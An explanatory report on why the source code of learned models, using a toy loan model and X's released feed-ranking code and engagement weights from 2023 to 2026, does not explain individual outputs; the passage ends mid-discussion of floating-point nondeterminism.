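# Explaining the outputs of black-box and grey-box machine learning models: what visible source code does and does not reveal

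## What are a black box, a grey box and a post-hoc explanation?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer works out part of a program's behaviour from examples. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, such as rejecting loan applications from people below a certain income. A programmer using machine learning instead writes a procedure that adjusts a set of numbers until the program's answers fit past cases. The resulting program, called a model, uses those numbers to answer new cases. Banks use models to score borrowers, doctors use them to read scans, and chatbots run on very large ones.

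A model can give accurate answers that nobody can explain. Engineers call a device a black box when they study it only through its inputs and outputs, and computer scientists have extended the term to models. PHG Foundation's *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a report from a British health-policy institute, defines a black box as a model whose internal workings the observer either does not know, or knows but cannot interpret. IBM's *What is black box AI?* traces these two situations to different causes. Some developers keep their code secret to protect intellectual property, while other models are so complex that even the people who built them do not understand exactly what happens inside. Publishing the code removes the secrecy but not the complexity, so a bank could put its whole scoring system online and a refused borrower might still not learn why. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research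 field that works on this problem.

### The parts of a learned system

A learned system, often called "the algorithm", has several parts, and a developer can release or withhold each one separately.

The training code reads the past cases, sets the general shape of the model and adjusts its numbers. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a function that produces another function. A learner L takes a dataset D of n past cases with their correct answers and returns a predictor b, which gives an answer b(x) = ŷ for a new case x. Much confusion about open code comes from mixing up L, which a programmer wrote, with b, which exists only after L has run on the data.

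The running code converts a new application into the predictor's input format, carries out the predictor's arithmetic and turns the resulting number into a decision. Training code and running code together make up the source code, the part of the system that programmers write (now often with AI help) and that people can read as text.

Training produces numbers called parameters, or weights, which are usually stored in a separate file from the source code. A simple model may have a dozen parameters. Deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of small units that multiply and add numbers, often have millions or billions, as Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues note in their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023).

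A company can also hide the training data. Scientific American gives the example of a program that finds dogs in pictures, where a company can hide the pattern-finding algorithm, the dog photographs or the finished dog spotter. The algorithm is often already public, so a company that wants to protect its investment hides the finished model or the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, divides the system more finely into training data, training procedure, architecture and trained model, any of which an auditor might or might not receive. Architecture here means the arrangement of layers and units, without the values that training gives them.

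Finally, a system produces records both when it is trained and when it processes a single input. A training run leaves logs, the version of the code used and the random seed, which is the starting number from which the computer generates its random choices. Together with the training data, these are the development records. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has a checklist for organisations that use AI in decisions, which includes records of which data trained the model, which data tested it and how each later version changed. A run on a single input produces activations, the values computed inside the model while it processes that input. The activations change from one loan applicant to the next, while the parameters stay the same. *Grey-Box Techniques*, a set of notes by the computer scientist Alan Dix, separates experiments that disturb a network's parameters from experiments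 that disturb its activations for specific inputs.

### A small loan model

A model with two inputs is enough to show these parts at work. Let x1 be an applicant's income and x2 the applicant's debt, both in tens of thousands. The model computes a score s:

s = 2·max(0, x1 − x2) − 3·max(0, x2 − 2) − 10·max(0, x1 − 20)

The expression max(0, z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The lender approves a loan if s is at least 2.

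Consider an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3, that is, 50,000 and 30,000.

1. Income minus debt is 5 − 3 = 2. This is positive, so the first max gives 2, and multiplying by 2 gives 4.
2. Debt minus 2 is 3 − 2 = 1. This is positive, so the second max gives 1, and multiplying by 3 gives 3, which the formula subtracts.
3. Income minus 20 is 5 − 20 = −15. This is negative, so the third max gives 0, and multiplying by 10 leaves 0.
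4. The score is 4 − 3 − 0 = 1.

Since 1 is less than 2, the lender refuses the loan.

The multipliers 2, 3 and 10 and the cut-offs 2 and 20 in the formula are parameters. The max operation, the order of the arithmetic and the approval threshold at s = 2 are part of the running code. The values 2, 1 and 0 from the max expressions are the activations for this applicant. The formula has the form of a tiny neural network with one layer of three units, and many real networks use the same max operation. Real networks are far too large to work through on paper. The loan model is a useful stand-in because a reader can check an explanation method's output for it by hand.

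### What counts as a post-hoc explanation

Some models' workings can serve as their explanation. Guidotti and colleagues list the few types that researchers generally accept as understandable: decision trees (branching sequences of tests on the inputs), sets of if-then rules, and linear models (which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results). Here, a white box is a model of this kind whose workings are visible and simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Size matters as much as type, since a very deep decision tree is also hard to follow.

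Other models need a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after training. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes these procedures as approximating a black-box model's reasoning from its record of inputs and outputs. This description is a little too narrow for the paper's own examples. One of them is the saliency map, which marks the areas of an image that most influence the output. The paper notes that saliency maps work only for models with gradients, such as neural networks. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as an input or internal value changes slightly, and it is generally computed from the model's interior. The paper calls such methods model-specific. It contrasts them with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which works on any class of model because it needs only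 the model's outputs. "Post-hoc" therefore describes when an explanation is produced and how it relates to the model, but not how much of the model the explainer could see.

An explanation may concern one output or the whole model, and Guidotti and colleagues formally define each task. To explain an outcome, a method takes the black box b and a dataset and finds a comprehensible local predictor c that imitates b. A second function then takes b, c and one record x and returns an explanation e of the answer for x. To explain the model, the method must find a comprehensible predictor that imitates b globally and derive from it a set of explanations for the model's overall logic. For the loan model, the local question is why the lender refused the applicant with income 5 and debt 3, and a correct answer may not hold for other applicants. The global question is how the model treats income and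 debt across all possible applicants.

Guidotti and colleagues distinguish two further tasks. In inspection, the analyst visualises some aspect of the model's behaviour, for example by plotting how the output changes as one input varies. In transparent design, the developer builds an understandable model directly from the data, so this is not post-hoc explanation.

Common post-hoc explanations include attributions, counterfactual explanations and surrogate models. An attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for a single output. Many attributions measure those shares against a reference input, or baseline, such as an average applicant. A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed a single output. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one, either near a single input, as in LIME, or overall.

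Any of these can be wrong about the model it describes. Guidotti and colleagues measure the quality of an imitation by its fidelity, which they calculate like accuracy but with the black box's answers in place of the true ones. A surrogate that agrees with the black box on 95 cases out of 100 has a fidelity of 95 per cent, whether or not the black box is right. Faithfulness is a stricter idea, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. A rule that refused every applicant with a debt of exactly 3 would reproduce the refusal in the example without resembling the calculation behind it. High fidelity is evidence of faithfulness, but fairly weak evidence if the test cases are few or all alike.

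### The rival meanings of "grey box"

The term "grey box", for a model between a black box and a white box, has no settled meaning. Here it means a model whose code, and sometimes whose parameters, a person can read, but whose individual outputs reading alone does not explain. No standard reference appears to define the term in quite this way. The nearest is a guide to attacks on machine learning systems by the US standards agency, NIST (2025), which describes a range of "gray-box" attackers. One knows a model's architecture but not its parameters, which is roughly the position of someone who has read the source code. Another knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. NIST's definition covers only what the attacker knows, not whether that knowledge makes any output intelligible. IBM uses "black box" even when the code is readable, describing open-source models that share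 their code as "ultimately black boxes" because users still cannot interpret what happens in each layer.

In work on AI audits, "grey-box" usually means partial access to a model's internals. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, take the term from security and software testing, where a grey-box tester knows part of a program's internal structure. Their grey-box auditor can see some internal information, such as activations or the probabilities from which a language model draws its next word. Their white-box auditor has full access to the weights, activations and gradients, and can train the model further. They class source code, along with documentation and training data, as "outside-the-box" access, so a person who had read every line of code and seen nothing else would not have grey-box access in their sense. Charnock, Tlaie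 and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use the same black-, grey- and white-box categories in their proposed access levels for outside evaluators under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This meaning is therefore the most likely to appear in policy documents, but *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), on audits under EU law, uses "grey-box" for access to the model together with its training data and history.

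Ali and colleagues use "grey box" to describe the model itself rather than the observer's access to it. Their grey-box models are ones that users can interpret to some degree if the designer has taken care. Their examples are Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables with probabilities attached to the links, and fuzzy rule-based systems, which reason with graded terms such as "fairly high income". In this sense, a model can be entirely public and still be grey or black. Classifications based on the model itself also vary. *A Data-to-Product Multimodal Conceptual Framework to Achieve Automated Software Evolution* (2024) lists Bayesian networks as white boxes and keeps "gray-box" for an ensemble that combines black-box and white-box models, such as a neural network and a linear regression. *CLIP-QDA* (2023) describes a "greybox" design by Bennetot and colleagues that runs the two kinds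 of model in sequence, so that a black-box model simplifies the problem and a white-box model deduces the final result from its output.

In an older meaning used by engineers, a white-box model rests on known physical laws, a black-box model on measurements alone, and a grey-box model on both. For example, an engineer might write down the equation for heat loss from a building and then fit the insulation value to a winter's temperature readings. Boos, Mälzer and colleagues (2025), in *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models*, report that the term is widely used but has no clear definition, partly because the rise of machine learning has shifted attention from where a model's knowledge comes from to whether anyone can understand it. They propose placing models on two axes, one for complexity and one for how far prior knowledge or data fitting shapes the model.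 Hooke's law of springs is in the white corner and a deep neural network is in the black one. The other two corners are different kinds of grey. The finite element method, which engineers use to simulate stresses in large structures, is "human-grey" because it starts from known equations but grows too complex to follow. A decision tree is "data-grey" because it comes from data but stays readable. Guidotti and colleagues would count the same tree as an understandable model without qualification.

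The meaning of "white box" also varies. Seldon's *White-box and black-box models*, part of the manual for Alibi, a software library of explanation methods, applies the term to any model that an explanation method can "look inside", including neural networks. The same network becomes a black box for the library's purposes if a few lines of code pass inputs to it and return only its predictions. Dix's glossary entry *white-box model* requires that the exposed internals be understandable to humans, and calls the billions of weights in a deep network "totally incomprehensible, even for experts".

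The disagreement between the definitions is clearest when they are all applied to the same model, such as a large open-weight network. The developer of such a network publishes its parameters and the code to run them but keeps the training data private. Meta's Llama language models have open weights, and IBM calls them black boxes.

| Whose definition | What settles the colour | The open-weight network is |
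|---|---|---|
| IBM | Whether users can interpret what happens inside | Black |
| Ali and colleagues | How far a person can interpret the model | Black |
| Boos and colleagues | Complexity, and reliance on data or prior knowledge | Black |
| NIST | What an attacker knows; here, all but the training data | Grey |
| The sense used here | Readable code and parameters, outputs not explained by reading | Grey |
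| Casper and colleagues | Access to weights, activations, gradients and further training | White |
| Seldon | Whether an explanation method can reach the internals | White |

Definitions of "black box", "grey box" and "white box" differ mostly because the terms mix two questions, what a person can see of a model and whether they can understand it. Casper and colleagues and Seldon define the terms by what a person can see, while Ali and colleagues define them by whether the person can understand it. A regulator who demands "white-box access" in the auditors' sense will therefore receive a lot of material, with no assurance that anyone can use it to explain the model's outputs.

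### Levels of visibility

It is safer to state what a person has access to than to call a model a black box or a grey box. Four levels of access cover most cases, and the loan model illustrates what each one adds.

- Query access is the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, and nothing more. An outsider can enter an income of 5 and a debt of 3 and receive the score of 1 and the refusal, then try other figures.
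- Code access is the ability to read the source code but not the learned parameters. The outsider can see that the program combines three max expressions, with names standing where the learned numbers will go.
- Parameter access means having both the code and the learned parameters, so that the outsider can run the model and inspect it. The full formula is now on the table.
- Development records add the training data, random seeds, version history and logs of particular runs: the past loans from which the lender's program learned, and the trail of how it did so.

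In this report, a model's colour depends on how much access a person has and how hard the model is to understand. Any model is a black box to someone who can only query it. The loan model is a grey box to someone who has only its code, but a white box to someone who also has its parameters, because that person can work out its output by hand. A deep network remains a grey box even to someone who has its parameters.

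Access in practice does not always follow these levels in order. Guidotti and colleagues point out that an analyst sometimes has less than query access, with only a fixed set of past decisions and no way to request new ones. An auditor may also receive training records without the model, or the model without the records. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat access to a model, information about it and the time allowed for the work as three separate matters. Some arrangements fall between query access and parameter access. A developer can let an evaluator run computations on a model's internals through a controlled interface while keeping the parameters on its own machines. In the most permissive version, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, the auditor can run any process on the system but cannot copy its parameters. How much of this access auditors need is disputed,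 partly on security grounds, because an outsider with a copy of the parameters has a copy of the model.

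## What does the source code of a learned model show?

The source code of a learned model shows what people decided about which information goes into the model, what it is trained to predict and how its predictions are used. X (formerly Twitter) is a good test case because it has published code for its "For You" feed several times since 2023, with different parts missing each time. The feed comes from a recommender system, a program that selects and orders posts for each user.

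### What the code contains

A person with code access to a system like X's can usually find eight kinds of information.

- Input features are the pieces of information that the model receives. A feature that appears nowhere in the code cannot affect the output directly, although another feature may act as a stand-in for it. The code of the loan model, for example, shows that the lender uses income and debt and not the applicant's address. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe several thousand features in X's 2023 ranking model, covering the user, the author, the post and past engagement.
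- Data preparation turns raw records into features. In the introduction to its older code, X lists a service that collects explicit signals, such as likes and replies, and implicit ones, such as visits to a profile. A reader learns from this that users send the system signals even when they press no button.
- The model's structure limits what it can take into account. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide to the current code from Elon Musk's AI company, describes a ranking model that cannot compare candidate posts with each other. A post's predicted engagement therefore does not depend on which other posts the model is scoring at the time.
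- The training objective is what the model learns to get right. X's ranking model learns to predict actions such as likes, replies and reports. It does not learn to predict whether a post is true.
- Hand-set weights are numbers that people choose for combining the model's predictions. Here, "weights" means only these numbers and not the learned parameters.
- Filters remove posts whatever their score. They can fully explain some individual outputs: if a user has muted a word, a post with that word will not appear, and nobody needs to examine the model to find out why.
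- Thresholds are the values at which the treatment of a case changes, such as the loan model's approval score of 2 or a maximum age for posts.
- Special cases are rules for particular groups or situations, such as extra reach for paying subscribers. Critics of a platform often look for these first, because a special rule is evidence of a deliberate choice.

Even complete source code leaves out the learned parameters, which vary with the training data. It also leaves out the data themselves, both the past cases the model learned from and the live information about a particular user and post. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) point out in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that outsiders cannot confirm from a release that the published code is the code in use.

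A release also exposes some components more fully than others. Bekavac and Mayer sort the parts of X's recommender into four classes. They mention Grok, xAI's language model, in their examples.

| Class | What an auditor can see | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that scales an account's reputation score to between 0 and 100 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values it runs with | The factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
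| III. Interface only | That the system calls a component, and which signals come back | The component that attaches Grok's annotations to posts |
| IV. Opaque | Only a name | An internal table of "evergreen" posts |

The visible code in the Class II example is easy to mistake for a complete answer. It gives a default factor of 0.75, but X can override that default in production, so an auditor knows that the system reduces these scores but not by how much.

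### March 2023: code without the model

Twitter first published its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. In the announcement, quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (mjtsai, 2023), Twitter said it was withholding the training data and "model weights", meaning the learned parameters, to protect user safety and privacy.

The release did make the general procedure clear, and Li and Gao describe its steps. The system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts for each request, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A simple statistical model narrowed the pool. A neural network called the Heavy Ranker then estimated how likely the user was to take actions such as liking, retweeting or replying to each remaining post, and a formula combined each post's estimates into one score.

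Readers could also settle some questions about special treatment. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, the political scientist Solomon Messing (2023) found that the code could double a paying subscriber's score among people who did not follow that subscriber, and quadruple it among those who did. He also discussed labels in the code that marked whether an author was Elon Musk, a Democrat, a Republican or a "power user". Twitter used these labels to collect measurements for the platform on which it tested new features. They are evidence that staff tracked how changes affected Musk's posts, but not that the ranking system favoured them. Twitter soon deleted this part of the code.

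Other readers misunderstood what they found. Some reported that Twitter was suppressing posts about Ukraine, but Messing traced the relevant code to Spaces, a separate audio product. Others said they had found the ranking weights, but the numbers belonged to a search tool that retrieves candidate posts. To interpret a line of code in a large codebase, a reader needs to know which part of the system calls it.

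Nobody could use the release to find out why a particular post reached a particular user, because that depended on the missing model. Questions about "shadowbanning" (limiting a post's reach without telling its author) also remained open, because Twitter had left out much of the code for detecting posts that broke its rules, including the training code for most categories of violation.

### The engagement formula

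The most informative part of the 2023 release was the formula for scoring posts. For each type of action k, the model predicts a probability p_k that the user will take that action. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight w_k and adds up the results:

S = w_1·p_1 + w_2·p_2 + … + w_K·p_K

In *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, ernests found that the main code contained only configurable settings for the weights, with a default value of 0. The actual weights came from a separate repository for machine learning code. Twitter soon replaced the first set it published. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* says this was because the company discovered that the numbers dated from before Musk's takeover. In the old set, a like counted for more than a retweet.

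In the corrected set, a like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1, a reply 13.5 and a reply that the post's author engages with 75. A report to the moderators had a weight of roughly −369, according to helloai, in *X just open sourced its algorithm*. At equal probabilities, a reply was therefore worth 27 likes. (Messing's article has 27 retweets, but the weights give 13.5.)

Suppose the system scores one post for two users, Ana and Ben. The probabilities below are invented, and the example leaves out the formula's other terms, such as those for profile clicks and video views.

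| Predicted action | Weight | Probability for Ana | Contribution | Probability for Ben | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Retweet | 1 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.002 | 0.150 | 0.0004 | 0.030 |
| Report | −369 | 0.0001 | −0.037 | 0.001 | −0.369 |
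| Score | | | 0.318 | | −0.300 |

Ana is ten times as likely to like the post as to reply to it, yet the two reply terms supply about 80 per cent of her positive total. Ben's one in a thousand chance of reporting the post is enough to make his score negative. The post and the weights are the same for both users, so the difference between Ana's score of 0.318 and Ben's of −0.300 comes entirely from the probabilities. The learned model produces those probabilities, and Twitter did not release it.

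Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, analysed the release in 2023 for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. He considered the formula the most important thing Twitter had revealed, since no major platform had published one before. It showed what the company counted as engagement. As far as he could tell, Twitter did not use predictions of passive behaviour, such as pausing over a post while scrolling. He welcomed this, because people pause over trashy content they would never choose to share. The formula also gave a large negative weight to feedback such as "not interested", so users could improve their feeds by giving more of that feedback.

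Narayanan's main point, however, was that the code leaves out most of the rules for ranking posts, which are in the learned models. He argued that Twitter could not release those models or their training data without violating users' privacy. Outsiders therefore could not run the system to see why it recommended a post. The formula also gave his point some support, because Twitter had to publish the weights separately. Companies adjust such numbers often and keep them apart from the code, which changes more slowly.

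He also warned against treating a score as a measure of reach. Doubling a subscriber's scores does not simply double their readers, because a higher score moves a post up some people's feeds and their reactions alter later predictions. The final effect might be smaller or larger than double, and only Twitter could measure it, by running an experiment on its users. Narayanan thinks that understanding a recommender's effects requires knowing how the company has configured it, what its models have learned and how users and the system influence each other over time. Publishing the code helps mainly with the configuration, which a company could disclose without the code.

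### From the 2025 update to the rewritten system

X added 65,319 lines to the old repository in a single update in 2025. (Social Media Today later reported incorrectly that the company had never updated the 2023 code.) The update connected Grok to the moderation, annotation and ranking of posts, but did not include Grok's prompts or parameters.

Bekavac and Mayer audited this version, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through the code until they found its source or reached something that X had not published. They found 13 such gaps, including missing models, services, lists of labels and configuration values. The parts that decide how to filter and rank posts fell into the two least inspectable classes. The repository also contained old code that the 2025 system no longer used, with 36 references to parameters. An auditor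 who did not check whether the live system could reach that code would have counted these references as further gaps.

On 20 January 2026, X published a rewritten system in a new repository. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes Musk's promise, made ten days earlier, to repeat the release every four weeks. The new ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and it uses a user's history of likes, replies and other actions. In their guide to the code, xAI's developers write that they have removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most hand-written rules. This made the code easier to read but less informative, because the model now learns what the old code spelled out.

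All the numerical weights in the engagement formula were missing. The guide names fifteen predicted actions, from liking a post to blocking its author, and explains that positive actions have positive weights and negative actions have negative ones, but it gives no values. The code used names such as FAVORITE_WEIGHT and REPORT_WEIGHT, but helloai found that their values were in a file the developers had not included, and the file was still missing in May. According to *X For You Feed Algorithm* (nisalrenuja, 2026), X can change these values while the system is running. A reader in January could therefore see which actions the model predicted and which filters applied, but could not calculate how many likes offset a block or reproduce any score.

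*Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the Leibniz-HBI media research institute in Hamburg, also notes that the training data and the final model are missing. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher there, argues that any political bias is now in the learned model instead of the code. He says the model learns to favour posts that attract reactions, and angry and populist posts attract many, so nobody has to write a rule favouring them. This is plausible, but the January code could not confirm or refute it. Wiedemann also says earlier versions of the code revealed a preference for Musk's posts, which is a stronger claim than the measurement labels Messing found can support.

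An update on 15 May 2026 included some learned parameters for the first time. xAI supplied a small, trained version of Phoenix in an archive of about 3 gigabytes, with a program that runs it from candidate search to final ranking. Outsiders could now enter a user history and see the scores the system produced. However, the small model has only two transformer layers, and its probabilities do not determine anyone's feed on X.

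### August 2026: the production weights

On 13 August 2026 X published the weights it uses in production. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), reports a weight of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for following the author, 5 for a reply or a quote and 20 for copying a post's link. The negative weights are −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report. Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, lists the same values, copied from the repository, and a weight of exactly 0 for a click on the author's profile. The January release had listed this action among the model's predictions, so a reader could reasonably have assumed that it affected the ranking.

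With the new weights, Ana's 10 per cent chance of liking the post and her 1 per cent chance of replying each contribute 0.05. Under the 2023 weights, the reply contributed 0.135, almost three times as much as the like.

The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of what people have already done. X's developers added this clarification the day after some users divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The developers also explained that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a typical user has probability p of liking a post, the possible like adds 0.5p to the score and the possible report subtracts less than 0.234p. According to a code comment described by Foreground Digital, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how rarely it occurs, so a large weight is weak evidence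 of what the company cares about.

The release answered many practical questions about the feed:

- Posts more than 48 hours old are not eligible.
- The system multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. This is the same figure as the default in the older code, but here it is a production setting.
- When an author has several posts in the running, each further one receives a lower multiplier, down to a minimum of 0.25.
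- A separate mechanism lifts posts with few views by small accounts, aiming for about the fifteenth or sixteenth position in the feed. Its settings include limits of 1,000 views, 1,000 followers and 24 hours.
- Reports count towards ranking only if the post appeared in the reporting user's home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore have little effect.

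X also published the code that filters posts by safety label, much of which outsiders could only guess at in 2023. Some labels, including those for certain kinds of spam and sexual content, stop the system from recommending a post to strangers but leave it visible to the author's followers. This can explain why a post suddenly stops getting new views while the author's regular readers still respond to it.

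An author still needs to know which labels X has applied, which the code cannot show. X therefore began testing a tool called Under the Hood with a random group of accounts at least a year old. According to Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, users need at least ten posts in the past month. They can download a file that summarises the labels on their account and posts. Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) criticises the tool for providing mostly raw, aggregate statistics. Authors can learn from such a summary that X restricted some of their posts, but it is much less useful for explaining what happened to a particular post. *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (Washenko, 2026) reports that X extended the tool in September to cover restrictions under local laws.

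Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, suggested that users give the code and their account data to a language model and ask what affects their posts' visibility. This could work well for filters and labels, which follow written rules, but it would work less well for ranking, which depends on Phoenix's predictions for every potential reader. The release includes training code, synthetic data and scaled-down configurations for outside experiments, which suggests that the full production model and the real user data remain private.

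The August release also came without proof that X runs the published code. Musk had promised in July to publish the company's entire codebase after a security review, and to let outside reviewers confirm that the live system matches it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, is somewhat sceptical of the promise, given how much X had withheld in 2023.

### Does Narayanan's analysis still hold?

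Some of Narayanan's observations are out of date. The repository now includes the engagement weights, so his remark that the formula "isn't actually in the code" no longer applies, although X can still change the numbers at any time. He also praised the absence of passive signals, but Phoenix now predicts how long a user will spend looking at a post, and this prediction has a positive weight of 0.004. The change supports his broader view that the configuration is worth publishing, because outsiders could not have checked this signal's weight without it.

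The releases also weaken his claim that privacy prevents a platform from publishing its models, because xAI published a small trained model in May. But his central argument does not depend on this claim. If X showed a post to Ana and not to Ben because a filter removed it from Ben's feed, the August code can explain the difference. If the post passed the filters for both of them, the code gives only the multipliers, and a person who wants an explanation still needs the probabilities that the production model computed for each user.

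Narayanan also argued that data matter more than code, because two models that learn from the same data by different methods will usually behave more alike than two that learn from different data by the same method. The move to a transformer makes this point more important. In 2023, readers could study the features and rules that Twitter's engineers had written by hand. Most of these are now gone, and Phoenix relies on patterns in users' behaviour that are not in the repository.

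His distinction between scores and effects has held up too. Li and Gao wanted to know whether X's formula helps posts from unreliable sources to spread. They could see from the code that the formula adds up all types of engagement, so that many expected likes can make up for a lack of expected replies, but not how much this mattered. To find out, they rebuilt the 2023 ranking system, calibrated a simulation on posts about the 2024 US election and tested different scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of unreliable sources and sometimes increased it. A rule that held back posts until the model predicted enough replies and quotes worked better. The researchers had no access to X's production logs, so they relied on the simulation, and its results may not carry over to the live platform.

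Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You* reports on a study that compared X users' feeds with the values those users said they held, and found a mismatch. This may be because the published formula rewards predicted engagement and has no term for a user's values, but the researchers needed evidence from users to discover the mismatch.

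## Why does the code not explain a particular output?

The code of X's feed explains how a post is treated up to the point where a learned model supplies the probabilities. Any system that learns from data has a similar gap, for four reasons. First, the learned parameters contain the decision rule. Second, the code does not determine what those parameters will be. Third, the full calculation behind an output is usually too long for a person to follow. Fourth, the output can depend on conditions during the run that appear in neither the code nor the parameters. More access removes only some of these obstacles.

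### The learned parameters carry the decision rule

The loan model's program reads its multipliers from a file. Suppose the lender trains the model again on a slightly different set of past loans, and the second multiplier comes out as −2 instead of −3. No line of the code changes. For the applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3, the score is now

s = 2·2 − 2·1 − 10·0 = 2

This meets the threshold, so the lender approves the loan it refused before. The code is the same in both cases, so someone reading it cannot tell which decision it will produce.

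The new multiplier does not change the output for an applicant with a debt of 2 or less, because the second max expression is then 0. So someone who knows that a parameter has changed still needs the applicant's figures to work out whether the change affected the output.

Releasing the parameters removes this obstacle, and the obstacle does not arise where programmers wrote the deciding rule by hand, as with the muted-word filter in X's feed.

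### The same code can produce different models

A reader without the parameters might try to recreate them by running the training code. This requires the training data, and even with the data it may produce a different model. Neural network training usually starts from random parameters and goes through the data in a random order, and both change with the random seed.

The loan model shows how this can matter. Suppose none of the past borrowers had an income above 20. The third max expression is then 0 for all of them, so its multiplier has no effect on how well the model fits their loans, and training leaves it at its random starting value. One run might end with −10 and another with −1. Both models fit the past loans equally well. Then an applicant arrives with an income of 25 and a debt of 3:

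- With −10, the score is 2·22 − 3·1 − 10·5 = −9, and the lender refuses.
- With −1, the score is 2·22 − 3·1 − 1·5 = 36, and the lender approves.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier with the same code and photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies were almost equally accurate, with an average of 75.9 per cent and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On average, two copies gave different labels to about 16 per cent of the ordinary test images and about 51 per cent of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of photographs showing familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

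Copies of a larger and more accurate classifier disagreed less often, on about 6 per cent of the ordinary images and 25 per cent of those in ObjectNet. These figures probably understate the larger model's disagreement a little, because its copies shared most of their training and differed only in the final stage.

Accuracy figures can also hide differences in what models rely on. The researchers produced 100 versions of a language model that scored how similar two sentences were. All of them matched human judgements about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how strongly each version linked occupations with men or women, and compared these links with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. These correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some seeds had produced models that relied much more heavily on gender than others. In a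 similar experiment, ten models for detecting eye disease in retinal photographs behaved alike on images from familiar cameras but differed on images from a new one.

Marx and colleagues, whose work D'Amour and colleagues cite, call such conflicts between equally good models "predictive multiplicity". They are a problem for anyone who has to justify a decision about a person. If two equally accurate models share the same code and training data, but one rejects an applicant the other would have approved, neither the code nor the data can explain the difference.

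Someone who has the lender's actual parameters can calculate a score without the seed. Underspecification is a problem for people who have only the code, and for people who retrain the model and assume they have recovered the original. It also remains a problem for anyone who asks why the lender ended up with this model rather than another.

### A complete trace is too long to follow

Given the parameters and the input, a computer can record every step that leads to an output. The loan model has eleven steps: three subtractions inside the brackets, three max operations, three multiplications, and two subtractions to combine the results.

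A language model with 8 billion parameters is small by current standards. To produce one token, which is a word or part of a word, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition:

2 × 8 billion = 16 billion operations

A person checking one operation per second without stopping would need about 500 years. The trace would fill 320 million pages if printed at 50 lines to a page, and the trace for the next token would fill as many again. The estimate is a little low for long texts, because the model does extra arithmetic to relate each token to the earlier ones.

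Removing parameters from the model would still leave a trace too long to follow. Søgaard (2024) notes in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* that some methods can remove 95% of a model's parameters with only a small loss of performance. Applied to this model, such a method would leave 400 million parameters and a trace of 800 million operations per token.

Reading the parameter file is no easier, partly because very different files can describe the same model. The loan model's three terms can appear in six different orders without changing any score, and a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders.

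The length of the trace is a problem even for the developer, who has the code, the parameters and all the records. To shorten it, someone has to decide what to omit and then check that the shorter account is still faithful to the model.

### The same model can give different answers

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical answers, but they often do not.

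For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, at a temperature of zero. It received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

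The differences come from rounding. Computers store most decimals to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

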